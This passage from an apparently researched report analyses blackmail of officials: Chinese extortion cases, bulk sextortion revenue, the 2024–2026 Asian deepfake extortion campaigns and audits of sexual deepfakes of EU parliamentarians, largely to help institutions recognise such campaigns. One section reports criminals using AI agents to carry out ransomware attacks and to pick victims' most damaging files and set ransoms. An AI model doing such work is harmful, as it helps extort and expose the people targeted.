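Over the same years, other blackmailers used genuine material against Chinese officials. In the south-western city of Chongqing, Xiao Ye and his accomplices paid women to have sex with officials and secretly filmed them. According to Shanghai Daily's *6 members of extortion gang get prison terms*, Xiao blackmailed Lei Zhengfu, the party secretary of a city district, for 3 million yuan in 2008. The next year he received 2 million from Zhou Tianyun, the president of a state land company. Caixin's *Police Officer Who Used Sex to Extort Millions From Officials Shocks China* (2021) describes a young auxiliary police officer in Jiangsu province who had affairs with nine officials between 2014 and 2019 and extorted 3.7 million yuan by threatening to reveal the affairs.

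| Material | People or letters | Yuan received | Yuan per person or letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake photographs, Wang Xiang | 27 | 23,000 | 850 |
| Fake photographs, gang of eight | 210 letters | 255,000 | 1,200 |
| Mostly fake photographs, The Paper's 70 cases | 331 | 13.2 million | 40,000 |
| Real affairs, Jiangsu officer | 9 | 3.7 million | 410,000 |
| Secret film, Zhou Tianyun | 1 | 2 million | 2 million |

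Zhou alone paid nearly eight times what the gang of eight got from all its letters. Some of that gap is unrelated to whether the material was real. The Chongqing gang picked men with access to a great deal of money, and the Jiangsu officer knew her targets for years. Forgers who wrote to strangers had neither advantage.

Relying on cases that ended in arrest distorts the table in both directions. A gang that posts hundreds of letters is likely to reach someone who calls the police, so forgers who wrote to only a few well-chosen targets may be missing. Officials who paid over a real affair may also be missing, because they had good reason to stay quiet. On the other hand, a genuine case that becomes public is probably an unusually large one, since a clerk who paid a former lover 5,000 yuan would not make the national news. The true gap between real and fake material could therefore be smaller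 than the table implies, though only a very large error would remove it.

The demands also differed. Wang Xiang and the gang of eight wanted money. Lei's blackmailer wanted building contracts, according to the Deccan Herald. In Hunan, three former officials hid a camera and a bug in the water cooler of Hu Jiawu, a local party chief, recorded him breaking party rules and demanded promotions. Hu reported them and kept his job. The Shaanxi official said people also used forged photographs to get business contracts, and that it was "pretty common" for officials to extort political gain from their colleagues. No court case in this record confirms either claim, but a colleague who wanted a favour would be much harder to catch than a stranger asking for a bank transfer.

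Lei's case also illustrates that a blackmailer's silence is unreliable, even when the material is real. Xiao made his demand in February 2008, and in November 2012 a journalist posted stills from the video online. The scandal brought down Lei and at least nine other officials.

### Threats with nothing behind them

Some extortionists have no compromising material at all. In bulk sextortion (sexual extortion by mass email), the sender claims to have hacked the recipient's computer and filmed them watching pornography, but usually no film exists. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti, 2019) measured what these emails earn by tracing payments in Bitcoin, a digital currency whose transactions are public.

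Researchers started with 4,340,736 sextortion emails that a security company's spam filter had caught between October 2018 and February 2019. The emails listed 12,533 Bitcoin addresses for payment, but only 245 of these had ever received money. They then looked for other addresses under the same control, since anyone who spends from two addresses in one transaction must normally hold the keys to both. This gave them 485 addresses. They discarded transfers among the senders' own addresses and any sum that did not match the amounts demanded, which left between 2,252 and 2,346 payments over 11 months. These totalled between $1.30 million and $1.35 million, or about $577 each. Addresses linked to a single controller received 88 per cent of the money.

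The study could not measure how many recipients paid, because the filter had stopped every email in the sample, but it did estimate the senders' costs. If they rented a network of hijacked computers at $10,000 a month for 100 million emails, they spent $110,000 to send 1.1 billion emails. About 190 payments would have covered that, or roughly one for every half million recipients.

Later studies found sums of the same order. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) traced $1.5 million to sextortion scams and $115.5 million to ransomware, in which criminals gain a real hold over victims by locking their files and often threatening to publish them. *Clean Up the Mess* (2024) found $1.9 million in sextortion payments to 560 addresses, and very little from threats to plant bombs or damage reputations. Sextortion seems to convince few people and to make its money through volume. The scams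 have persisted nonetheless, and Kopriva (2025), in *A quick look at sextortion at scale*, gathered about 1,900 messages spanning four years. The security company Aviatrix reports that, in what appears to be the same sample, 28 per cent of the payment addresses had received nothing and the median address had received about $4,315.

On these rough figures, an extortion email sent without any compromising material earned about a tenth of a cent, a faked photograph of the recipient about $200, and a real film of Zhou Tianyun about $320,000. Generative AI lets someone who would once have sent a bluff send a faked photograph instead. The extortion campaigns against officials from 2024 to 2026 used AI-made images in this way.

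### Two arguments about cheap forgery

People have drawn opposite conclusions about how cheap forgery affects blackmail. The blog nicholasjohnson.ch (2022) describes the usual first reaction, which is that blackmail will become much easier because nobody needs real photographs any more, and then discusses blackmail under the heading of plausible deniability. The opposite view is that cheap forgery makes blackmail unworkable, because the target can deny a real video if anyone can fake one, and a forger can't sell silence if anyone can make another fake.

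The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned in Lawfare of blackmail by fake video, which they expect to grow. Their longer paper, *Deep Fakes*, explains why people with nothing to hide might still pay. Targets may doubt that they could prove the video false, or expect the proof to arrive too late and reach too few people. A blackmailer no longer has to find someone with a secret, can approach thousands of targets, and can choose the timing.

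Neither argument holds for every target, and the inequality helps to identify which targets each one fits. The figures below are invented and use the same 100-point scale as the deputy minister's in the first section. The last column, (r − c) × L, is the largest cost of compliance that a calculating target would accept.

| Threat | L | r | c | Largest D worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording with one holder | 100 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 50 |
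| Forgery that the target can quickly disprove | 40 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Forgery, where any accusation starts an investigation | 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 |

The pessimists about blackmail have a strong case in the second row. A minister whose employer will listen, and who can show where she was that night, gains almost nothing by complying. She might conceivably pay a small sum to make the nuisance stop, but she would not sign a bad permit. Forgery is also a poor way to control someone for long. John Vassall spied for eight years, and a faked picture would have had to keep frightening him all that time.

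In the third row, denial does not help the official, because superiors will investigate anyway. But the forger's promise of silence is worthless, so the official will still give up only a little. An official might pay 20,000 yuan but not hand over a contract. This matches the Chinese record fairly well, with many modest payments and few known concessions. Chesney and Citron's argument therefore fits best where demands are small and targets are many, or where an accusation does damage whether or not anyone believes it.

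A deadline can make a forgery much more dangerous. Suppose an election administrator receives a fake video three days before the poll. Publication before the poll would do her 100 units of harm, because nobody could examine the video in time, while publication afterwards would do her only 20. If she refuses the demand, there is a 0.6 chance that the video comes out before the poll, for an expected harm of 60. If she complies, the chance before the poll falls to 0.1 and the chance afterwards is 0.5, for an expected harm of 10 + 10 = 20. She would therefore be better off accepting any demand that does her less than 40 units of harm, even though the forger might still publish after the poll. That limit is ten times what she would accept over a fake that she could quickly disprove.

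That calculation leaves out later demands. It also leaves out the real offence she would commit by complying, as with the deputy minister's permit, which the blackmailer could then use against her instead of the fake. The deadline is the part of such a threat that an institution can best counter. If a colleague can take over the administrator's decision at an hour's notice, the forger has nothing left to gain from threatening her.

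The likelihood that a forger will publish after a refusal, r, depends on what he wants. Someone who has written to 200 people gains little by publishing any one picture and risks giving the police more evidence. For bulk threats r may therefore be close to zero, which is a good reason to refuse. For an adversary who wants a particular official out of the way, publication may serve just as well as obedience. He may not bother with a threat at all, because contacting the target leaves a trail and gives her time to report it. Cheap forgery may therefore lead hostile states and political rivals to discredit their targets rather than coerce them, but no one has the data to test that yet.

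The two arguments also work against each other over time. If forgers send more fakes, more people learn that such pictures are usually false, and each new one frightens its target less. Doubt also spreads to genuine recordings, which lets guilty officials dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. But general disbelief takes time to build, and it did not protect Shuangfeng's targets while the public still readily suspected officials of misconduct. Building that disbelief also costs money. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) points out that generating a fake is cheaper than authenticating one thoroughly, so a ministry that receives 50 false videos may spend far more examining them than the sender spent making them.

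### The labour of extortion

Besides making the picture, a gang had to choose its targets, write to them, reply to those who answered and collect the money without getting caught. In the Shuangfeng arrests, police seized more than 30 computers, 30 mobile phones and 300 bank cards. The bulk emailers of 2018 did almost none of this work. They copied passwords from old data breaches into their messages to look convincing, but didn't ask for more money when they had a password. They also reused Bitcoin addresses across campaigns, so they couldn't tell which threats worked.

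Fakes now take very little money, effort or skill to make, according to *Deepfake It ‘til You Make It*, a report by Sancho, Gariuolo and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro. In 2026 criminals began giving AI other parts of the work too. In July security researchers at Sysdig described an extortion attack in which an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself, broke into a victim's systems and adapted when a step failed. Pal's *AI agent reportedly carried out an entire ransomware attack on its own* (2026) emphasises how little people had to do, while CNN Indonesia's *Minim Tangan Manusia, Ransomware AI Bisa Serang Korban Sendiri* (2026) adds that hackers still did the preparation. In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described an attack on schools in which people and an AI agent shared the work, the first such combination that the security company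 Bitdefender had investigated.

Two reports from the autumn of 2026 bear more directly on compromising material, because both describe criminals using AI to decide what to threaten and how much to demand. A gang called TITAN says its system sorts stolen documents by confidentiality, picks out the files that would most damage the victim's reputation, looks for signs of tax evasion, and then works out the largest ransom the victim could certainly pay. The gang claims to process up to 700 gigabytes in under an hour. Samusenko (2026), in *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists"), took this account from researchers at the Russian security company Positive Technologies. TITAN has a motive to exaggerate, but members of another gang, The Gentlemen, had less reason to boast when they discussed building something similar in private chats that later leaked. In November, Israel National News' *Using AI agent*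 (2026) reported that Russian hackers had stolen hundreds of thousands of files from an Israeli company, then used AI to set their $500,000 demand and negotiate.

It is unclear how common this is. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* does not settle this, because a link to AI could mean anything from a translated email to a fully automated break-in. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that some hackers are launching so many attacks with AI that they have no time to collect the ransoms, so collecting the money may now be the slow part.

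These attackers all targeted organisations and used genuine material, but they automated the work that once limited blackmail of individuals. Montesinos needed a staff and hidden cameras to collect secrets about judges, and the Soviet secret police needed officers to keep and consult their files. A program that can find a company's most embarrassing documents could also search a ministry's stolen email for an official with an undeclared debt, a disciplinary record or an affair. Judging by the Chinese evidence, real secrets like these are worth far more to a blackmailer than a faked photograph, and they can support a demand for a contract or a promotion.

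A ministry also needs to prepare for blackmail based on real secrets. If someone steals its personnel, medical or disciplinary files, or a senior official's mailbox, it should assume that the thief can quickly work out who in them has something to hide. The ministry needs to warn everyone named in the stolen material before a blackmailer contacts them, and tell them whom they can go to if that happens.

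## Recognising an extortion campaign: the cases of 2024 to 2026

The extortion officials have reported since 2024 is much cruder than using a program to search stolen files for secrets. Politicians and public servants in seven Asian countries and territories received pictures that seemed to show them in bed with a stranger, with a demand that they pay or get in touch. The senders had put faces from public photographs on other people's bodies.

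### The campaigns in order

In a first wave in March and April 2024, more than 170 people in Singapore told police that they had received letters containing obscene photographs with their faces added, according to the Singapore Police Force's *12 Persons Investigated Following Police Investigations Into Extortionary Mails Involving Manipulated Photographs* (2024). The sender told them to write to an email address or face the consequences. One 50-year-old wrote and later transferred S$20,000. The police did not give the recipients' occupations, so it is unclear how many held public office.

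The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the Next Target?* reports that 30 local councillors from five South Korean cities complained to police in the first 17 days of November 2024 about pictures they had received by email. All were men, mostly in their 20s to 40s. The sender claimed to have evidence of their crimes and supplied a QR code for paying about $50,000 in cryptocurrency.

Hong Kong's legislators were targeted next, or possibly first. Police there counted more than a hundred victims from early November, according to *Regulation of productions involving artificial intelligence technologies*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to a legislator. But Marketing-Interactive's *HK lawmakers receive scam emails featuring AI-generated naked visuals* reports that some lawmakers had received the same email over six months earlier. That would put the start close to the Singapore letters. In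 early December, Macau's security secretary, Wong Sio Chak, confirmed that several lawmakers and officials from different departments had received similar threats. *Lawmaker complains of deepfake sex tapes targeting him, other officials* (Marques, 2024) adds that Wong remembered similar blackmail from more than a decade before.

Extortion emails containing deepfake images reached Singapore's public service on 26 November 2024. Within two days, over 100 recipients in more than 30 agencies had reported them to GovTech, the government's technology agency, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024). The sender demanded 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency whose value tracks the US dollar.

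Vietnam's campaign is harder to date. By January 2025 it was common enough that the information department of Đắk Nông province (Sở Thông tin và Truyền thông Đắk Nông) sent every local agency a circular warning about spliced personal images, *cảnh báo thủ đoạn cắt ghép hình ảnh cá nhân* (2025). It describes the usual targets as men with money and standing, including some heads of agencies. In April the Ministry of Public Security said that more and more officials and businesspeople were receiving extortion threats of this kind. VietNamNet's *Chinese scammers use AI deepfakes to extort Vietnamese entrepreneurs* reprints one that gave the recipient three days to pay 80,000 USDT.

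In March 2025, district chiefs in the Taiwanese cities of New Taipei and Tainan received letters postmarked in Hainan, a Chinese island province. The Taipei Times reports that each contained a lewd picture, a WeChat account and a phone number for recipients who wanted to "handle the matter as soon as possible".

On 12 September 2025, the Malaysian member of parliament Wong Chen told police about an anonymous email demanding 100,000 USDT within three days, according to Bernama's *Four Reports Of AI Video Blackmail Attempts Targeting Elected Officials Received* (2025). By 15 September, The Star's *Blackmailed with deepfakes* (2025) listed 12 recipients, including the communications minister, two deputy ministers, two senators and a state assemblyman.

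| Date and place | Targets | Form | Demand | Known loss | Result when last reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2024, Singapore | Over 170 people, occupations not given | Letter | Write to an email address | S$20,000 from one person | 12 people under investigation |
| November 2024, South Korea | 30 local councillors | Email | About $50,000 | None known | Senders unidentified |
| November–December 2024, Hong Kong | Over 100 people, including legislators | Email | Make contact on WhatsApp, then pay | None by 18 December | No arrests |
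| November 2024, Singapore | Over 100 recipients in more than 30 agencies | Email | 50,000 USDT | None by 28 November | Investigation open |
| November–December 2024, Macau | Several legislators and officials | Email | Make contact on WhatsApp | None by February 2025 | Investigation open |
| Early 2025, Vietnam | Provincial leaders, other officials, businesspeople | Email, text message, letter | 80,000 USDT in one case | 80,000 USDT from one person, occupation not given | Arrests in Vietnam and China |
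| March 2025, Taiwan | District chiefs in two cities | Letter | Make contact on WeChat or by phone | None known | Task force at work |
| September 2025, Malaysia | At least 12 politicians | Email | US$100,000 | None known | Senders unidentified |

The Macau figure comes from Macau Daily Times' *Authorities deny deepfake fraud or extortion cases* (2025), and the Vietnamese loss comes from a Ho Chi Minh City police report in VietNamNet.

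The one American case looks different because the sender may have been targeting one person. OECD's *Indiana State Representative Targeted by AI-Generated Sextortion Deepfake* (2025) records a threat over a manipulated photograph of a state representative from South Bend, and no other Indiana legislator seems to have reported the same thing.

The Malaysian campaign is the latest one against officials to have drawn wide coverage. If coverage has really fallen in 2026, the senders may have given up on politicians, or newspapers may no longer treat such emails as news.

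### Signs that a threat is one of many

The most useful sign is repetition. Singapore's ministry found that every email had the same text and the same picture, apart from the face. In Hong Kong the same naked woman appeared beside one lawmaker after another, and one picture still had the logo of iQIYI, a Chinese video platform, in the corner. Wong Chen compared his picture with that of Rafizi Ramli, a former economy minister, and found that they matched down to "the fold of the pillows and blanket", according to MEXC's *Malaysian PMs blackmailed with AI deepfake*. Two men could not both have been photographed in identical bedding beside the same person in the same pose, so at least one of the pictures had to be false. Comparing a dozen such pictures is enough to expose the forgery without laboratory analysis.

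A second sign is the story that comes with the picture. In Hong Kong, Vietnam and Malaysia, the sender posed as a private investigator whom an unnamed client had hired to follow the target. This story would explain why a stranger has the film and might sell it to the person in it. The Hong Kong message came from someone who "only wants money, not trouble", according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong police investigate emails containing fake images of lawmakers*. VietNamNet's *AI-enhanced scams threaten Vietnamese leaders and high-profile individuals* quotes a message to two provincial leaders that said "I'm just trying to make money". The sender in Malaysia told targets they should be grateful.

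The faces came from web pages that officials can hardly take down. Singapore's ministry traced the faces to open sources such as LinkedIn. The Asia Business Daily's *Could it be Mayor?* reports that the sender in South Korea used identity photographs from council websites, and the Đắk Nông circular mentions workplace websites. Recipients may therefore recognise their own official portrait in the picture. None of the messages quoted in the press contains a private fact about its recipient.

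Most of the campaigns relied on a still picture. In Hong Kong, in Malaysia and in Singapore's November emails, the sender described it as a frame from a video. Some recipients in Hong Kong could not open the attachments. Vietnamese police warn that senders put a play symbol on a still to make it look like a paused film. A still presented as video is becoming a less reliable sign of such a campaign, because VietNamNet also reports fabricated clips, and these are easy to make. On 19 November 2024 Yoon Young-hee, a Seoul city councillor, showed the council chamber a video of the mayor as a muscular actor, which she had made for free on her phone in under a minute.

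The targets were also overwhelmingly men. Macao News' *Scammers are trying to blackmail local legislators with deepfake images* reports that a female legislator in Macau told a newspaper she knew of no women who had received the emails. Reusing one stock scene of a couple and swapping the man's face each time would explain this, but the senders could easily prepare another scene to target women.

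An AI system can write a different message and generate a different bedroom scene for every name on a list, at little extra cost. Recipients could not recognise such a campaign by comparing what they received. They would have to rely on weaker signs, such as a stranger's demand for cryptocurrency and a message built entirely from public information.

Extortionists can also base demands for money on real images. In July 2025 police in Quang Tri, Vietnam, described a ring of more than 100 people in Cambodia whose targets included officials and civil servants. Its members posed online as attractive young women, won the target's trust and persuaded him to send intimate pictures. Other members then edited the pictures and made the threat, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Police bust Chinese-led extortion ring in Cambodia targeting Vietnamese victims*. Eleven of the ring's bank accounts had taken in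 about 300 billion dong, or $11.5 million. An official who receives a threat after weeks of chatting with a new online friend is probably dealing with a similar group, and comparing pictures with colleagues will not help him.

### How comparing notes exposed the campaigns

A councillor in Daegu, South Korea, searched his inbox and found an extortion email only after other victims had mentioned theirs in a national group chat for young local councillors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Evidence of Crime Exists, Contact Immediately*. In Malaysia, Rafizi told the public about the threat he had received, and Wong Chen soon announced that he had received the same one, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Rafizi tells of blackmail bid using doctored sex video*. The New Straits Times then printed the near-identical frames side by side, according to Must Share News' *10 Malaysian politicians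 targeted in AI sex video blackmail, scammers demand S$127K*. Wong called the attempt "lazy and unprofessional". Bill Tang, a Hong Kong lawmaker, had made the same complaint about the Hong Kong emails on Facebook ten months earlier.

Singapore compared the emails centrally. Police had received a little over 20 reports by 27 November, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Emails* (2024). A day later, GovTech had heard from more than 100 recipients, and the ministry said publicly that all the emails were the same. It added that Hong Kong legislators had received similar emails on 23 November.

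Once two politicians have published matching pictures, a third recipient has much less to fear from his own. L, the loss from exposure, therefore falls for everyone on the sender's list, including people who never mention receiving a picture. The Shuangfeng gangs' targets a decade earlier did not have this protection, because telling anyone risked an investigation.

Someone has to speak first, and some of these recipients had reasons to feel safe doing so. Politicians such as Rafizi and Tang had their own public audiences, and some of the Singapore emails went to agency mailboxes, so the threat was never private. Chan Foong Hin, a Malaysian deputy minister, told an aide to file a complaint. The Taiwanese envelopes carried an instruction for the addressee to open them personally, which would have kept an aide from seeing the threat.

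### Who sent them

Vietnamese police have given the fullest account. The Ministry of Public Security blamed a group of Chinese nationals who obtained SIM cards with help from taxi drivers, money changers and SIM sellers on the Vietnamese side of the border. The group went back to China to make the pictures and send the threats, and sometimes returned to deliver letters to homes and offices. Their partners laundered the money through rented bank accounts in Cambodia. This is the police's version, given while the investigation was still running. The ministry's totals of nearly 1,000 victims and about $8 million also cover dating scams, fake tax officials and courier fraud, so they don't show how much the pictures earned.

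Singapore's police also pointed to organised crime. In 2024 they investigated 12 people suspected of supplying bank accounts, SIM cards and digital identity log-ins to scam syndicates abroad. Police elsewhere have established very little. Hong Kong police had made no arrests by mid-December 2024, and South Korean police were still asking whether one organisation was behind all the emails there. Malaysia's police chief thought that groups seeking profit might be responsible, but his officers had not identified them, according to Focus Malaysia's *PDRM probes AI-generated porn threats against 10 politicians* (2025).

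The campaigns in Hong Kong, Vietnam and Malaysia shared a private-investigator story, which suggests a connection, though no police force has publicly linked them. One group may have run all three, or several may have copied or bought the same script. The Hong Kong email mixed the traditional characters used in the city with the simplified ones used in mainland China, so its writer may have been from the mainland.

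The strongest hint of state involvement comes from Taiwan. The envelopes gave the Communist Youth League of China, the party's youth wing, as the sender. The Hainan postmark is fair evidence that the letters came from the mainland. The sender's name is weak evidence of state involvement, since anyone can write a return address. An intelligence service trying to recruit district chiefs in secret would be unlikely to name its party, though an official body trying to frighten them might. The police set up a task force to find the sender and the motive.

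Rafizi suspected something more targeted than a scam. He said that Apple had warned him four times since November 2024 of attacks on his devices with "mercenary spyware", and he thought the email might be another attempt. But the same email went to at least 11 other politicians, some as junior as a state assemblyman, which makes expensive spyware seem unlikely. *Govt vows firm action over AI-generated blackmail emails sent to nine lawmakers* (The Vibes, 2025) reports that Chan saw a scam with nothing political about it. The sender may still have had some local knowledge. *Everything you need to know About the PKR ‘sex scandal’ deepfake blackmail* (Sinar Daily) reports that Rafizi thought the blurry room looked like the one in an earlier video, and his party had been through a sex scandal before.

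Overall, the evidence points to gangs. The senders asked for cryptocurrency, wrote to people of every rank and, in Singapore, sent the threat to shared agency mailboxes, where it could not put private pressure on anyone. Fake sexualised images of exiled Hong Kong activists are more likely to have been politically directed, because the activists had an obvious political enemy. Ted Hui, a former legislator now in Australia, blamed "Beijing loyalist groups" for emails about him, according to The Sun Malaysia, though police were still investigating.

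### Whether anyone demanded a decision

No sender in these campaigns asked for a vote, a ruling, a permit or any other official act in the reported messages. Where senders named a price, they wanted money. The closest thing to a political demand in the same reports was a threat that involved no picture. Weeks before Rafizi received the email, someone stabbed his 12-year-old son with a syringe, and his wife received texts reading "Be quiet. If you continue, AIDS." Rafizi suspected a link to a case he was looking into.

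That record is only partly reassuring, because four of the eight campaigns in the table opened by ordering the target to make contact. The sender in Hong Kong made it clear that he wanted payment, and the Singaporean who wrote back in 2024 lost money. No one has said publicly what a Taiwanese district chief would have been told on WeChat. A legislator who answered might have been asked to pay $50,000 or to do something that only a legislator could do.

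### Those who paid and those who refused

The counts in the table add up to a little over 400 people, excluding Vietnam, Macau and Taiwan, where nobody published a usable total. One of these people is known to have paid. The Shuangfeng letters seem to have worked about 3 per cent of the time, and at that rate there would have been around 12 payments.

Some of the difference may be real. Recipients in 2024 had probably heard of deepfakes, and police warnings came quickly. The demands were also high. A Shuangfeng forger collected an average of about $7,000 from each official who paid him, while these senders first asked for $50,000 or more, though those in Hong Kong invited recipients to negotiate. But the totals consist mostly of people who reported the threat, who are the least likely to have paid.

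Official statements of "no loss" also cover short periods. Singapore's came two days after the first email, Hong Kong's about six weeks into the campaign, and Macau's about two months after its lawmakers spoke up. Even people with nothing to hide do not always file a report. Malaysian police knew of ten targeted politicians in mid-September 2025, but only four had filed formal complaints.

The Vietnamese cases suggest what may be missing from the record. VOV's *Quang Tri police uncover transnational extortion ring exploiting sensitive content* says that many of the ring's victims paid and chose not to go to the authorities. They had sent real images, so they had more to hide than someone whose face was pasted into a fake. But a businessman in Ho Chi Minh City who was threatened with fake videos also kept quiet at first. According to China Daily, he paid the group 500 million dong, about $20,000,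 and went to the police only when the threats continued. If the group had stopped after the first payment, his case would probably not have been recorded.

Refusing to pay was usually safe, as far as anyone knows. The accounts of the campaigns against officials mention no case in which a sender published the picture. Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *Understanding and protecting against Deepfake technology* (2025), written after emails reached many of the city's public-sector organisations, calls such threats typically empty. But Quy, a Vietnamese man interviewed in Lao Dong's *Risk of being blackmailed by sensitive images created by AI*, refused to pay for a picture made from his holiday photograph, and the sender immediately spread it on social networks.

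## Recognising fakes published to discredit or drive out

Officials who received the extortion emails could compare them. When someone publishes a fake to discredit or intimidate an official, she has no such message to compare, and she may first hear of it from a neighbour, a journalist or a search engine. Her colleagues have to judge it by where it appeared, who received it and when it came out.

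### Sexual fakes of members of parliament

By one 2024 estimate, 94 per cent of fake intimate images are on websites dedicated to them, which few officials have reason to visit. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (2026), Benjamin Shultz's audit for the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, is the fullest count of politicians on such sites. In July 2026 he searched for the names of 5,872 sitting members of the EU's 27 national parliaments on 160 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women in public life. He divided the sites among eight custom Google search engines, collected the results automatically and sorted each valid hit into one of six categories. He downloaded no images and had no contact with the people who make them.

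Shultz got hits on 36 of the sites. They concerned 138 women and nine men from 22 countries, or about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. After adjusting for age, migration background, seniority, political leaning and national law, he estimates that the odds of exposure (the number of people affected divided by the number unaffected) were 33 times as high for women as for men. The published totals imply roughly 1,930 women and 3,940 men, which gives a ratio of about 34 without the adjustments. The ratio is imprecise because so few men were found. With 12 men instead of nine, the unadjusted ratio would have been about 25, and with six, about 50.

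To test the method, Shultz ran 100 invented names through the same search. Seven matched real adult performers, and the rest produced nothing. He concludes that the hits for politicians reflect deliberate targeting. But women members turned up at about the same rate as the invented names. Most adult performers are women, so any coincidental matches he failed to weed out would inflate the women's total.

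A hit did not always mean that a fake existed. According to Rochel (2026), in *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* ("At least 147 MPs became targets of sexualised deepfakes"), the search led directly to fake images or videos in 38 cases. Many of the other members appeared on what Shultz calls gateways. These pages show a politician's biography and ordinary photographs beside a link to a "nudifier", an app that makes fake nudes from photographs of clothed people. Some also rate the women's bodies and link to their social media accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026). A visitor can make a fake without anyone else seeing it, so an office that finds such a page has a warning but no picture to disprove.

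Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, repeated the search for the European Parliament at the end of September.

| | National parliaments | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Members searched | 5,872 | 720 |
| Websites searched | 160 | 200 |
| Women found | 138 (1 in 14) | 46 (1 in 6) |
| Men found | 9 | 4 |
| Members with a fake image online | 38 | 8 |

The gap between the two headline rates, one in 14 and one in six, probably overstates the difference in risk. Fake images were online for about 2 per cent of the women in national parliaments and 3 per cent of those in the European Parliament. Much of the remaining gap may come from the longer list of sites and from weaker kinds of hit. For 37 of the 50 members of the European Parliament, at least one hit was a search record for a page that no one could find. Some of those pages may never have existed, because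 spammers sometimes use a politician's name just to attract searches.

Among women in national parliaments, current and former ministers and party leaders were more exposed than their junior colleagues. Women in countries with laws against deepfakes were no less exposed than women elsewhere. Shultz attributes this to weak enforcement, but many of the sites operate from outside the EU, and some of the laws are new, such as Italy's, which dates only from October 2025.

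Search records also outlast the sites. More than a month after authorities seized CFAKE, a large site, Shultz found 47 of its records in Google's index. An ordinary Google search did not bring them up, Tech Times UK reports, so a curious colleague would probably miss them. In late September, nearly four months after the seizure, CFAKE results still came up for ten members of the European Parliament.

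### Whether targets leave or fall silent

In *A Weapon Against Women in Politics*, a study for the American think tank New America, Stephan (2025) collected 100 reported cases of fake intimate images of politicians and officials in 14 countries. Only three of the targets were men. The women included presidential candidates, ambassadors, civil servants and city commissioners. At least 21 cases involved conventional photo editing, so not all the images were made with AI. Stephan searched only for reports in English and could not check them independently, so the collection cannot show how common such fakes are.

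Her clearest example of a departure is Sabrina Javellana, a city commissioner in Florida, whose harassers used Instagram photographs from three years before she took office. She made her accounts private, dressed differently in public and stopped walking alone at night. She could not afford to have a lawyer pursue every person responsible, and she decided not to run again although she was confident of winning. Azma Bukhari, information minister of Pakistan's Punjab province, stayed out of public view for several days after a fake video spread, then took the case to the Lahore High Court.

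The harasser may also be a colleague. In Australia, a co-worker made sexual deepfakes of at least 16 civil servants. Police told the victims that they could not charge him, because the pictures had stayed on his phone and there was no evidence he had shared them.

People deterred from ever running are harder to count. Susanna Gibson narrowly lost a race for the Virginia legislature after a Republican operative passed recordings of her and her husband having sex to the Washington Post. The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024) reports that young women then told her they had been put off running by fear of similar treatment. Her recordings were genuine, but fakes would cause the same fear. Rochel reports that 119 members of the European Parliament wrote in an open letter after Shultz's audit that any young woman considering a political career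 must now reckon with this happening to her.

Surveys give some idea of scale, though they cover abuse in general. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that 22 per cent of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered leaving political work completely, according to Shultz and colleagues. In a global survey of 14,000 girls and young women that Stephan cites, half had faced harassment for voicing political opinions, and a fifth of those had censored themselves online as a result. Some of the women who left the British parliament before the 2019 election cited abuse and intimidation, but they did not give fake images as the cause.

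In the one experiment on whether explicit fakes deter people from entering politics, reported in *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians' Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects*, 1,904 Americans saw a mock social media feed with an explicit, private or neutral picture of an invented politician. Those who saw the explicit fake were no less interested in entering politics themselves. This result may not apply to a woman who is thinking of running and has just seen a fake of someone on her own council. Not all targets retreat. When the European Parliament figures came out, its president, Roberta Metsola, wrote that the fakes made women there "louder", as Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026) reports.

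None of this work follows targeted and untargeted politicians over time. A researcher could compare the share of the 138 women on Shultz's list who stand again at the next election with the share among women of similar age, party and seniority who were not on it. For now, there is good evidence that some women change how they live and work after being targeted, but much weaker evidence on how many leave politics.

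### Fakes sent to the people around a target

A harasser can also send the fake to people who know the target. This happened to two critics of the Hong Kong government in 2025, according to The Star's *Exiled Hong Kong democracy activists say they're targeted by fake sexualised images*. In Britain, someone sent fake, sexually explicit images of Carmen Lau to her neighbours, and she learned of them from her local member of parliament. In Australia, someone emailed Ted Hui's former workplace posters advertising sexual services with his wife's name and photograph. The emails came in August, the month his family was granted asylum. Earlier that year, letters with false claims about Hui had been sent to Australian addresses.

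Hong Kong's authorities had offered a bounty of HK$1 million (about $130,000) each for Lau and Hui. The letters targeting Lau allegedly came from Macau. Hui blames loyalist groups and believes they had the Hong Kong government's approval or consent. Police in both countries were investigating, but neither force had publicly identified a sender. An Australian task force on foreign interference was also investigating letters that offered rewards for information about Hui's family.

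These fakes did not need a large audience or much realism because they reached the neighbours and the former employer, whose opinions mattered to the targets. The letters also showed both families that someone knew where to find them. An official's security office should therefore treat a fake sent to her home, her children's school or her husband's employer as a sign that someone has researched her life, and ask what else that person knows.

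### Fakes released just before a vote

At least 42 of the cases in Stephan's collection occurred at critical political moments, such as a campaign or the weeks before an election. That number may be high partly because reporters watch candidates closely during campaigns. In 2022 a fake video of Cara Hunter, a politician in Northern Ireland, spread weeks before an election, and she had to decide whether to respond immediately or wait until after the vote.

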